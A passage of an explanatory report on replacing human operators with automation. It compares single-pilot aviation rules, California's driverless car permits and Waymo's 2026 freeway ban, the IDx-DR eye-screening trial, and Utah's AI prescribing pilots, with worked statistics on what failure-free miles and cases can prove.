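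Manufacturers could sell aircraft that need fewer pilots, and pilots' unions have jobs to protect, but neither interest makes the arguments wrong. The unions mainly argue that two pilots check each other, share the work and can replace each other, and these points match the gaps the researchers found. In December 2026 the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) joined the pilots' campaign to keep two pilots in every passenger cockpit. ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight* quotes an official as saying that "one pilot means no backup". That is true of SiPO, but under eMCO a second pilot would be on board, though asleep. The federation says some airlines support eMCO.

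EASA is still preparing for more cockpit automation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the agency was moving towards separate AI requirements for different areas of aviation.

The United States once placed the burden of proof on the case for a second pilot. In 1984 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began to grant exemptions that let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citation business jets that normally require two. According to the FAA's *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026), the agency reasoned that no data specifically showed that similar Citations flown by one pilot were less safe than these jets flown by two. It also expected the exemptions to produce useful data.

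In September 2026 the FAA ended the Citation single-pilot exemptions. *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization* (Godlewski, 2026) reports that the accident rate with one pilot was twice the rate with two. The agency had denied or withdrawn the exemptions of 13 of the 14 training providers after finding problems that included improper training and falsified records. The lack of a second pilot may therefore account for only part of the difference in accident rates.

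Business aviation groups asked the FAA to release its data, according to Ryan's *Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot Exemptions* (2026). In October, FAA head Bryan Bedford acknowledged that the decision had seemed abrupt but said it rested on years of data. He agreed to keep discussing it, according to AIN's *Bedford Agrees To Continue Cessna Citation Single-pilot Discussion* (2026).

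## Driverless cars in California: permits, mileage and the 2026 freeway ban

California sets out steps for companies that want to remove a car's driver, whereas Europe's aviation regulator left aircraft manufacturers to work out how to justify removing a pilot. California rewrote its rules on 28 April 2026. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes three stages. A company tests its cars with a safety driver, then without one, and only then applies to offer them to the public.

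California removes the human operator in stages. A company qualifies for each stage with evidence from the one before, and the department can send it back to an earlier stage. In November 2026 the department sent Waymo back, but only for freeway driving. Waymo runs driverless taxis in more than a dozen American metropolitan areas.

### Three stages

California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* contains the detailed rules for the first two stages. Before a car goes on a public road, the company must test it in controlled conditions that imitate its operating domain as closely as practicable. On the road, the test driver must be able to take over immediately. Test drivers must have no drink-driving convictions in the past ten years, and their training must include practice in recovering from dangerous situations.

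| Stage | Who is in the driver's seat | Test miles a light vehicle needs first | May the company charge fares? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | A trained test driver | None on public roads | No |
| Driverless testing | Nobody | 50,000 with a test driver | No |
| Deployment | Nobody | 50,000 more without a driver | Yes, with separate approval from the state's utilities commission |

The company has to spread these miles over the whole operating domain. Heavy trucks need 500,000 miles at each stage, and vehicles that cannot exceed 25 miles per hour need 10,000. Covington, a law firm that advises the industry, calculates that the stages add up to at least 100,000 miles for a driverless car and a million for a driverless truck.

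A testing permit lasts two years. According to California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a deployment permit stays valid until the department suspends or revokes it or the company gives it up. While it holds a deployment permit, the company submits crash reports and quarterly figures on miles driven, system failures and cars that got stuck in a traffic lane.

Since 1 July 2026, a police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can issue a notice to the manufacturer, as there is no driver to fine. The manufacturer must pass the notice to the department within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer marks the behaviour as dangerous.

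### When the operation changes

A deployment permit covers a particular operating domain, so a company needs an amended permit before it expands. Seven changes require an amendment: a different level of automation, a new type of road, a top speed more than 15 miles per hour higher, a new area, a new make or model of car, different days or hours, and the removal of a restriction on driving conditions. For a light vehicle, an amendment requires an updated safety case and another 25,000 test miles.

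A company can replace the software that drives the car without a new permit, as long as the replacement doesn't bring about one of the seven listed changes. One practical reason is that the California DMV requires companies to issue updates at least once a year or as often as safety demands. Another is that if a company had to drive 25,000 miles before correcting a dangerous fault, its cars would keep driving with the fault in the meantime. But an update can also introduce a fault, and the car's permit would still be based on the record of an earlier version.

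The system that replaced the operator in a driverless car may change several times a year, whereas an elevator's controls stayed much the same for decades and inspectors worried mainly about wear.

### Fourteen elements and an undefined standard

Mileage is only one condition for a permit. The company must also describe a safety case with 14 elements. Some concern the car, such as its system design, its operating domain, and the tests the company has run. Others concern people, including maintenance crews, remote staff, firefighters, and passengers who might misuse the car. The company must also describe its safety management system (its procedures for finding and correcting hazards) and give examples of incidents the system has handled.

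The evidence must cover two kinds of danger that engineers treat separately. Functional safety concerns what happens when a part breaks, as the direction wire did on the Yokohama train. Safety of the intended function concerns harm from a system in which nothing has broken, such as a car that mistakes a closed lane for an open one even though its sensors and computer all work.

The rules require a company to identify in its application the common or restricted conditions in which its cars cannot drive or cannot drive reliably. Examples in the rules include fog, black ice and construction zones. The company must also explain how its cars will react when they encounter these conditions.

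The department approves a deployment application if it is satisfied, based on the company's testing, that the cars do not pose an "unreasonable risk" of an accident, death or injury. Covington points out that the rules do not define this term. The older wording, "safe to operate on public roads", was no more precise.

An undefined standard lets the department weigh circumstances that nobody foresaw when writing the rules. It also leaves companies unable to calculate how much evidence will be enough, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether the department has treated two applicants alike. EASA's test for airliners used a flight with two pilots as its baseline, but California does not say whether driverless cars are measured against an average driver, a careful driver or some fixed number of deaths.

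California's rules still demand more than the federal government does. For nearly a decade, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has invited manufacturers to publish voluntary safety self-assessments, which it neither approves nor comments on. Covington says manufacturers have tended to submit high-level descriptions of their products. In California, the department reviews the safety case and can bring in outside experts.

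### What failure-free miles can prove

The state's mileage requirement sounds like a safety test, and a little probability shows how demanding a test it is. Suppose that a car has the same probability *p* of failing on every mile, and that a failure on one mile has no bearing on any other. The probability that it drives *n* miles without a failure is

(1 − *p*)^*n* ≈ exp(−*np*)

If *p* is large, a long run without failures is unlikely. To rule out a failure rate of *p* or more with confidence 1 − α, the run must be so long that a car with that rate would complete it with a probability of at most α. Setting exp(−*np*) equal to α and solving for *n* gives

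*n* = ln(1/α) / *p*

For 95 percent confidence, α is 0.05 and ln(1/α) is almost exactly 3, which gives the 3/*n* rule of thumb. For 99 percent confidence, the rule becomes 4.6/*n*.

If *n* is 50,000 miles, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is 6 per 100,000 miles, or about one every 17,000 miles. At that rate, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would have a failure about every 17 months. This might be tolerable if a failure means stopping for no reason, but not if it means hitting a pedestrian.

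Fatal crashes are far rarer, at very roughly one per 100 million miles for American drivers. The table shows what it would take to demonstrate a lower rate. The last column assumes a fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 150 miles a day.

| Failure rate to rule out, with 95 percent confidence | Failure-free miles needed | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 6 per 100,000 miles | 50,000 | 8 hours |
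| 1 per million miles | 3 million | 20 days |
| 1 per 100 million miles | 300 million | 5½ years |

A single fatal crash along the way would raise the last requirement to about 470 million miles, whoever was to blame for it.

The formula also shows that a dangerous car could easily pass. A car ten times as deadly as the average driver would have a 99.5 percent chance of completing its 50,000 miles without a fatal crash, and one a thousand times as deadly would have about a 61 percent chance.

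These figures are optimistic, because both of the formula's assumptions fail on real roads. One is that the miles are independent. All the cars in a fleet run the same software, so if one fails in a particular scene, the next one to arrive will probably fail there too. Repeated trips down the same quiet street also add miles but little information. A fleet's 50,000 miles can therefore contain far fewer than 50,000 independent trials.

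The other assumption is that the system and its surroundings stay the same. Strictly, the mileage count should restart at zero after each software update. To keep the old miles, a company has to argue, from engineering and repeated tests, that the update could not have made the car worse at anything it used to do well.

Results from miles driven with a test driver depend on both the car and the driver, so they are useful only if the company works out what the car would have done each time the driver took over and counts the bad outcomes as failures.

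Driving 50,000 miles can therefore reveal a car that fails often. The failure rate this rules out is about 6,000 times the human rate of fatal crashes, so the safety case needs other evidence to cover the gap. Engineers can simulate rare scenes or stage them on a closed track. They can also count events that are more common than crashes and may lead to them. The California DMV asks applicants for a year's data on two such events, hard braking and cars getting stuck.

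### Waymo's record

Waymo has driven far more than the minimum. By June 2026 its cars had covered more than 270 million miles without a driver, and the company calculated that they had been in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Waymo puts the reduction in serious crashes at 95 percent, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

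The comparison is between Waymo's rate of injury crashes per mile and that of human drivers. Waymo counts only "rider-only" miles, with nobody at the wheel, so no test driver was there to prevent crashes.

Chance is unlikely to explain a difference this large. At a hypothetical rate of 3 injury crashes per million miles, human drivers would have 810 in 270 million miles, and an 82 percent reduction would leave Waymo with about 146. A count of that size typically varies by about 24 either way by chance, which would put the reduction between 79 and 85 percent.

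The larger uncertainties are in the human benchmark. Many minor crashes between human drivers are never reported to the police, while driverless car companies have to report theirs to the federal government. An analyst has to add an estimate of the unreported human crashes, and a high estimate makes the driverless cars look better. The type of road also matters, because freeways usually have fewer injury crashes per mile than city streets. A fair benchmark should use human driving on the same mix of roads, in the same places and at similar times of day.

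The estimated reduction in injuries also depends on which human drivers are used for comparison. The average driver, who is sometimes drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone, is the right comparison for estimating how many injuries would be avoided if driverless taxis replaced ordinary driving. A comparison with a sober, attentive taxi driver would probably show a smaller reduction.

Waymo also has an obvious interest in the answer. However, the 82 percent reduction is so large that the benchmark would have to be more than five times too high for Waymo's cars to be only as safe as the human drivers.

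There is much less evidence on deaths. Even if there had been no fatal crashes in the 270 million miles, the 95 percent upper bound would be about 1.1 per 100 million miles, roughly the human rate. The record gives good reason to believe that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile. Serious crashes are down as well, which suggests that the cars also kill fewer people, but the record alone cannot establish this.

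### The freeway ban

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025, after years of driving on California's highways, as Paoletto reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). The service started before the state's new mileage rules, and the 2026 freeway ban tested the department's enforcement powers more than its permit stages.

On 18 May 2026, Waymo cars drove into active construction zones. The company paused its freeway rides and issued a recall, which for a driverless car can mean a software change. According to Potter, it filed a federal report in June describing more than a dozen entries into closed freeway work zones. It resumed the rides later that year.

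On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass California Highway Patrol cars on Interstate 280 during a traffic break, in which police drive slowly ahead of the traffic to hold it back. Video shows an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

The department restricted Waymo's permits on 11 November, and the order became public six days later. A spokesman said the company's driverless freeway operations posed an "imminent hazard" because its cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026).

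Unlike "unreasonable risk", "imminent hazard" is defined: it means a condition with a substantial likelihood of severe injury if operations continue until an investigation is complete. The department can therefore act before anyone is hurt and before it knows the cause. A company can ask for a hearing, which must take place within 21 days, but the restriction stays in force in the meantime.

Waymo replied that the Route 101 entries had caused no injuries or collisions and called them "largely isolated incidents". It was right about the injuries and collisions, but the order concerned what might happen next. The description "largely isolated" is hard to reconcile with KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), which reports that the November incidents came after restrictions and corrective actions that had followed those of May. When a fault returns after a repair, the company has probably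 misunderstood the fault or fixed it for only some of the situations that trigger it. Either explanation weakens the safety case, which depends on the company's ability to find and correct hazards.

The order covers both Waymo's driverless testing permit and its deployment permit, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The company can still test on freeways with a trained specialist in the car, and it says it will. Freeways are therefore back at the first stage, while city streets remain at the third. Without the division into operating domains, the department would have had to either stop the whole service or leave the cars on the freeway.

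Waymo also paused its freeway rides in the rest of the country, where the department has no authority. Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026) lists the five areas that had freeway rides: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. This was a sensible response to a software fault, because the same program has to recognise closures in Phoenix and California, even though they may look different.

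To get the restriction lifted, Waymo must show that its corrections work. According to Potter, the department wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, and has set no timetable.

### How a good average can hide a dangerous gap

Driverless cars can reduce injury crashes by 82 percent and still pose an imminent hazard. The overall crash rate is an average of the rates in different situations, weighted by how much of the driving happens in each. A rare enough situation barely affects the average, however badly the car handles it.

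Let *h* be the human rate of injury crashes per mile. Suppose a driverless fleet's rate is 82 percent lower, or 0.18*h*, except in closed work zones, where it is 1,000 times the human rate. If one mile in 100,000 runs through such a zone, those miles add 1,000*h*/100,000, or 0.01*h*, to the average. The overall rate becomes 0.19*h*, and the company can still report a reduction of 81 percent.

None of the reported entries into closures hurt anyone, so the gap has not added to the injury figures so far. Miles driven through a closure count as safe when the crew is at the other end of the site.

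An average over all miles also does not show how the risk is divided. Passengers and other motorists share most of the benefit of the low average, while a gap in how the cars handle construction closures endangers road workers, who are on foot and rely on the closure to keep traffic out.

The ban could cause more injuries than it prevents if passengers switch to cars with human drivers and Waymo's freeway driving is otherwise as safe as its overall record. Judging this argument requires a separate crash rate for freeways. Waymo's published averages do not settle the question, because the record through June 2026 can include only about seven months of public freeway service, with a pause in May.

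Counting closures would measure the problem better than counting miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that a car enters fewer than one in 1,000 of the closures it meets, a company would need about 3,000 encounters in a row without an entry, all with the corrected software. Test drivers can make such a trial safe, but the company would have to count every entry that a driver prevented. Staging closures on a track would speed up the trial, but only for the layouts that testers think of, and they could easily overlook a police traffic break, which has no cones or signs.

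### The remote assistant

People can help a driverless taxi remotely, and California distinguishes a remote driver, who steers or brakes the car in real time, from a remote assistant, who gives it information, advice or a new goal when it cannot handle a situation. Both must be able to make the car stop and stay stopped. A remote driver needs a special permit and a clean driving record, while a remote assistant needs training and an ordinary driving licence.

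Software has taken over routine control and most fault detection from the operator, and staff in an office now handle much of the recovery. Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, distinguishes two remote jobs by who is supposed to notice a problem. A supervisor watches continuously and must intervene without being asked, while a person who only responds to the car's requests relies on the car to detect that it needs help.

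That dependence matters at a closure. If a car mistakes a closed lane for an open one, nothing prompts it to request help. The remote assistant takes part only in decisions the car refers to them, which exclude the mistakes it makes with the most confidence.

Remote staff can also make mistakes. Koopman recalls in *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI* that a Waymo car went through a red light in January 2024 after a remote operator gave it a wrong command. A moped rider, apparently reacting to the car, fell and slid, but no injuries were reported. He also cites a federal accident investigation of a case in which remote staff contributed to a car's failure to stop for a school bus.

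The industry argues that assistants advise and the software drives, so assistants have no responsibility for safety. Koopman tests this with an imaginary shuttle that follows a fixed path and only has to obey traffic lights. At first a driver sits on board and works the pedals. The company moves the driver to a remote office with a video link, then replaces the pedals with two buttons, "stop" and "go". Software gradually takes over until it asks the person only when it cannot tell whether a light is red or green. Finally, the company changes the person's job title from driver to assistant. Koopman finds no step at which the person stops being responsible for pressing "go" at a red light, other than the company's own announcement.

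This affects how people hit by the shuttle can seek compensation. Koopman argues that a victim can sue a careless driver and the driver's employer for negligence, but if the law recognises no driver, the victim has to prove that the product was defective, which is slower and more expensive. He writes as an engineer and does not claim to be a lawyer, and courts may find other ways to hold companies responsible.

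Much of the dispute depends on how often the car does what the assistant says. "Advice" is a fair description if the software checks the answer against its sensor data and often rejects it, but if the car nearly always goes when the assistant answers "green", the assistant is controlling it at that moment. Companies could measure how often the car follows the assistant's answers from their logs.

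The 82 percent figure from Waymo's crash record describes the software and remote staff together, at the staffing levels and response times of that period. It doesn't show how safe the same cars and software would be with half as many remote staff. The safety case California requires partly addresses this, because the company must report the average and longest delays on the data link and explain how it decides how many assistants to have available.

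The rules also require remote staff to answer emergency officials within 30 seconds. That is quick enough when a taxi is parked in front of a fire engine. But a car at 65 miles per hour travels more than half a mile in that time, so on a freeway the car itself has to detect hazards and respond to them.

### The UN regulation

On 24 June 2026, two months after California's rules, a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global regulation for fully automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, the regulation has support from the United States, China, the European Union, Japan, Britain and Canada. The forum also prepared a parallel set of technical rules. The proposal for these, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires a safety case and tests in simulation, on a track and on real roads.

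| | California | UN regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | No "unreasonable risk", undefined | No unreasonable risk, and driving at least as good as a competent human's |
| Testing | 50,000 miles per stage for light vehicles, plus the tests in the safety case | Simulation, track tests and road trials, with criteria for the credibility of the test tools |
| Safety management | The company describes its system in the safety case | Auditors examine the company's system |
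| After approval | Crash reports, quarterly data and police notices | Continuous monitoring and reporting, with a data recorder in each vehicle |

The audit examines the organisation as well as the car. This suits a product that changes often, because an auditor can check how the company tests each update, whereas a fixed number of miles is evidence only about the version that drove them. An audit can also find the kind of confusion over responsibility that let the Yokohama train's design through. But a company can follow good procedures and still overlook a hazard. California's mileage rule provides little evidence about rare accidents, though it forces a company to put its cars on real roads, where they may encounter situations its procedures don't cover.

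The competent human driver is a more definite standard than unreasonable risk, and a stricter one than the average driver, because the average includes drunk drivers. It could also reveal failures that an average hides, such as driving into a closed work zone, which a competent driver seldom does. But authorities would have to apply the standard to each situation. If they applied it to driving as a whole, a good enough record on ordinary roads could offset the failures at work zones. EASA's researchers faced the same choice over solo pilots and judged each situation separately.

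Both sets of rules rely on reports from cars in service, so their effectiveness depends heavily on which events companies have to report. A car that drives into a closure and out again may not fit any of California's quarterly categories, because it has not crashed, become stuck or obviously malfunctioned. The department can demand information after a credible report from the police or the public, including one on a public website. The public learned of the Interstate 280 episode this way, from a video taken by someone else on the road.

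## Autonomous diagnosis and prescribing in US medicine

A doctor who reads an eye scan or signs a prescription is an operator in the loop. American regulators have let companies remove the doctor's approval in two ways. After a trial measured how often IDx-DR was wrong, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it in April 2018 to detect diabetic eye disease without a clinician reading the image. In 2026 Utah began letting AI systems prescribe to real patients. Physicians check every decision at first and are meant to check fewer later.

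### The trial behind IDx-DR

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. Treatment works best early, but fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have eye examinations as often as they should. A worker in a family doctor's office photographs both eyes, and the IDx-DR software reports whether it has detected more than mild disease. If it has, the patient goes to an eye specialist.

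*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care practices. Existing staff with no experience of eye photography took the photographs after four hours of training.

For the reference standard, certified photographers took a second set of images covering more than twice as much of the retina. Three expert readers in Wisconsin graded these images without seeing the software's result, and the majority grade was used. IDx, the manufacturer, paid for the trial, so an outside company locked the software and kept IDx away from it and the results until the data were final.

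| | Sensitivity (share of people with the disease whom the system flags) | Specificity (share of people without it whom the system clears) |
|---|---|---|
| Rate the trial had to rule out | 75% | 77.5% |
| Preset target | 85% | 82.5% |
| Result | 87.2% | 90.7% |
| 95 percent confidence interval | 81.8 to 91.2% | 88.3 to 92.7% |

Both estimates exceeded their targets, but the confidence interval for sensitivity starts at 81.8 percent. The trial therefore showed that true sensitivity was above 75 percent, but not whether it was above 85 percent.

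Of the 819 participants the researchers could fully analyse, 198 had the disease, and the software missed 25 of them. It flagged 37 of the 38 people whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease. It also flagged 65 people who did not have the disease, but a specialist examines everyone it flags before any treatment.

IDx-DR can also fail to give a result. It rejected the photographs of 33 of the 852 people who had a reference grading, even after repeated attempts and drops to widen the pupils. Ten of the 33 had the disease. Counting them as misses would lower the raw sensitivity from 87 to 83 percent, so a rejection is safe only if the practice then refers the patient. Another 40 people had no complete reference grading. Even if the software had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7 percent, still above the rate the trial had to rule out.

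Ophthalmologists appear to find fewer cases than the software does. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined eyes directly found between 33 and 73 percent of cases, judged by the same grading scale. Those studies involved different patients, so the comparison is only rough. An almost identical version of the software had detected 97 percent of cases in a laboratory dataset, ten points more than when ordinary clinic staff used it and the reference standard was stricter.

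A specialist examining an eye may also notice other diseases. The software did not flag six people whose optic nerves looked abnormal, and the researchers estimated that about two of them had glaucoma. The trial was not designed to measure how often such diseases would be missed without a specialist.

Later results depend heavily on the grading criteria. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management of Diabetic Retinopathy*, a review, describes a Dutch validation study in which sensitivity was 91 percent under one set of criteria and 68 percent under another. For sight-threatening disease it was only 62 to 64 percent. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, a study at a German diabetes centre, describes software that sorts patients into four grades, so a severe case graded as moderate might count as a miss and still reach a specialist. The low sensitivity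 for sight-threatening disease may therefore be less alarming than it looks. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* cites the manufacturer's report that more than 1,000 clinics have the system, but this figure doesn't measure how many flagged patients saw a specialist.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and a profession's regulator can jointly agree not to enforce a particular rule against one company for a limited time. The office's first medical agreement was with Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions that a clinician has already written. The parties signed in October 2025, and the service opened in January 2026. According to Mello's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), the service covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression.

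The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the procedure for renewing a prescription with software. A patient proves their identity and photographs the old label or bottle. The software looks for a newer prescription in pharmacy records, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illness. It either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It cannot start a new drug or change a dose.

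Nolla Health's pilot, which began on 5 October 2026, goes further because its AI diagnoses acne and writes the first prescription. The service starts at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

| Physician's role | Doctronic, as first agreed | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| Approves each prescription before it is issued | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
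| Reviews each decision afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to the 500th patient |
| Checks a sample | 5 to 10 percent, monthly | Weekly |

Utah's general description of such pilots differs from these figures for Nolla. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, two independent physicians must approve every prescription in the first stage. A company can apply to move to the next stage only after its AI has agreed with physicians at least 95 percent of the time across hundreds of cases and has never missed a "hard stop", a condition that should block the prescription. The last stage has monthly audits of at least 10 percent of cases.

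In the second stage, the AI prescribes without a physician's approval, and a physician reviews the prescription afterward. This review can still prevent harm because a patient takes a medicine over weeks, so a physician who spots a mistake the next day can stop the treatment before the patient has taken most of it. Reviewing a driverless car's crash comes too late to prevent the harm from that crash.

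### What 100 or 500 clean cases can show

By the 3/*n* rule used for driverless cars, 100 cases without an error rule out an error rate above about 3 percent, and 500 rule out one above about 0.6 percent. Serious harms from common medicines should be much rarer than that. The table shows the chance that a review of every case would include at least one instance of a given harm.

| True rate of the harm | Chance of seeing it in 100 patients | Chance of seeing it in 500 patients |
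|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% |

Nolla would therefore pass both gates more often than not even if it had a fault that seriously harmed one patient in 1,000. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 cases without such harm.

Even these figures hold only if the reviewers notice every error. If they miss half, 500 cases with no reported errors rule out only an error rate above 1.2 percent. The state could measure how many errors reviewers miss by adding known mistakes to their queue. Physicians who review a decision soon after the AI makes it will also miss reactions that take weeks to develop.

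The sample for the hard stops is even smaller. If ten of the first 500 patients are pregnant and the AI blocks all ten, the true miss rate could still be as high as 26 percent. Engineers can test a fixed rule much better by running it on thousands of invented patients, but those tests cannot account for a patient who does not know that she is pregnant. A human doctor who relies on her answer would be misled too.

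Doctronic's original gate had a similar weakness. It required 250 patients, which at one renewal each comes to about 1.3 renewals for each of the 192 drugs, so the pilot could have advanced with some drugs never tried. The state has since changed the rule so that each group of medications advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group, and only with the state's approval. Prescriptions for allergy tablets therefore no longer count toward the total for blood thinners.

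### Doctronic's first five months

In May 2026, the state published results from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and escalated the other 28 percent, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Physicians agreed with 91 percent of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, before deciding on the rest. So in about 6 or 7 of every 100 requests, the AI would have renewed a prescription that a physician wanted to look into first.

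A second physician then reviewed those disputed cases. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that at least one of the two physicians found renewal appropriate in 97 percent of the recommended renewals. Doctronic would meet the 95 percent threshold that the state describes for pilots like Nolla's on this combined figure, but not on the first physician's verdicts alone. The second review could only raise the approval rate, because no one rechecked the renewals that the first physician had approved.

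The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians, and they judged each case on the information the AI had collected. If the AI failed to ask about a symptom, the reviewer might see no reason to disagree. The Yokohama train's direction check had the same flaw. IDx-DR's expert readers, by contrast, worked from separate, better images. Utah has begun an independent review, which would be more convincing if its physicians interviewed some of the patients themselves.

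Nobody had reported a serious safety incident about three months in, while physicians were still approving every renewal, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the risk from its disagreements with physicians as minor to moderate at worst. Outside testers who tried to trick the system found possible weaknesses. The office said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

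### The drug list and escalation

Case counts this small cannot establish that serious errors are rare, so the pilots rely on limiting the harm an error can do. Nolla's AI may prescribe only creams and gels, such as tretinoin and azelaic acid, which rules out isotretinoin, a powerful acne drug taken by mouth. It must turn away children, people with severe acne, and anyone who is pregnant or breastfeeding, or escalate their cases. A wrong decision within those limits will usually mean irritated skin or acne that does not clear up.

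Doctronic's list excludes controlled substances, injections and short courses of antibiotics, but it leaves more room for harm. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) states that the list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, yet it calls for laboratory tests for several drugs on the list. The memo proposes that patients on blood thinners answer questions about bleeding before every renewal and see a physician after about 90 days. It also recommends removing flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, and the state has done so.

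The AI has something close to a safe state because it can escalate a decision to a physician. The agreement requires it to escalate when a case is complex or the information conflicts. Patients can ask for a physician at any time, and pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and send it back to a physician. The pharmacist is the most independent of these checks, since the AI, like a driverless car, may not recognise its own mistake.

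Escalating too often can also endanger patients, who may run out of blood pressure tablets while waiting for a physician. Physicians judged 31 percent of Doctronic's escalations overly cautious. Adam Oskowitz, a Doctronic co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more. That would change the behaviour measured in the first 250 reviews, whereas the IDx-DR trial tested locked software. A company that loosens its escalation rules should have to repeat at least part of the review.

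### Who answers for a mistake

IDx-DR's manufacturer accepts liability by contract in place of the clinician, which *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls exceptional. This arrangement puts the cost of errors on the company that can correct the software.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says a licensed physician's name is on every prescription and that the licensing standards for physicians are "untouched". But under the Doctronic agreement, the state licensing division will not take action under several of those standards against a physician whose only role is to be the named prescriber. This is fair to physicians, who could hardly have prevented an error in a case they never saw, but it means the name on the prescription provides less accountability than a patient might assume.

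Patients can still sue, but Doctronic's terms of service said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In its May memo, the state asked Doctronic to delete the malpractice clause and not apply the cap to renewals. The state's later agreement with Nolla, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), forbids such disclaimers from the start. The state also requires companies in its pilots to carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI, or to insure themselves.

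### What would stop the pilots

Utah can end the Doctronic agreement at any time and for any reason. If the company breaks its obligations, the state can demand a plan to fix the problem and cancel the agreement if the plan is inadequate. The agreement expires after 12 months unless the state extends it. Its benchmarks, such as the rate of agreement with physicians, have no passing scores, so the office uses its own judgment to decide whether to advance or stop.

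Nolla's pilot has a more automatic safeguard. The company must report a severe adverse event, a critical system failure or a data breach within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to approving every prescription. This safeguard works only if the company learns of the harm, and a patient with a bad reaction may stop using the cream without reporting it. Nolla's agreement runs for 12 months from launch.

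### The medical profession's objections

The Utah Medical Licensing Board learned of the Doctronic pilot only after it had started. In April 2026, eleven of the board's fourteen members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that a renewal is an occasion to reassess the patient, and that a patient who keeps renewing without being reassessed may stay on the wrong treatment for years.

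The state refused the next day. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Division of Professional Licensing said that physicians were still reviewing every renewal and that medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch. These were good reasons not to stop the first phase, but the board's objection applied mainly to later phases. The state has since set up a working group with the board, which now sees new proposals before approval.

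In the state's May memo, the office answered more fully by comparing the AI with ordinary practice. Utah pharmacists can already give emergency refills without the prescriber's permission, and busy clinics often approve queues of requests with little review. About 22 percent of Utah adults have no primary care provider, so requiring a full medical record would exclude many of the people the pilot is meant to help. The office therefore recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records but not require it. It also acknowledged that the comparison is weakened because missing records matter most in long-term illness and because pharmacists talk to patients face to face.

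The American College of Physicians (2026) objected that agreement with physicians does not by itself show that an AI is safe, and asked for independently validated evidence before Utah reduces the reviews. It also warned that reviewers may trust the AI too readily. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, feared that physicians would approve the AI's decisions without scrutiny, and complained that companies' evidence often came from settings other than those where the AI would be used. Doctronic's proposal, for example, cited a study of 500 urgent-care visits in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2 percent of the time. Treating urgent-care patients is a different task from renewing long-term medicines, and Doctronic's founders were among the study's authors.

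Public Citizen also pointed to legal scholars who think autonomous prescribing systems are probably medical devices under federal law. Utah says its agreements cover only state rules and don't affect the FDA's powers. If the FDA considered the question, it could ask for a trial like IDx-DR's before the physicians reduce their oversight.

Mello worries about "scope creep", in which a company changes an accepted tool with less scrutiny than the tool first received. Doctronic already hopes to add injectable drugs, including some for diabetes. Its gate is 250 prescriptions for each group of drugs, however dangerous the drugs are. If wrongly renewing a new drug would do ten times as much harm, Doctronic would need about 2,500 cases without an error to keep the expected harm within the same limit.

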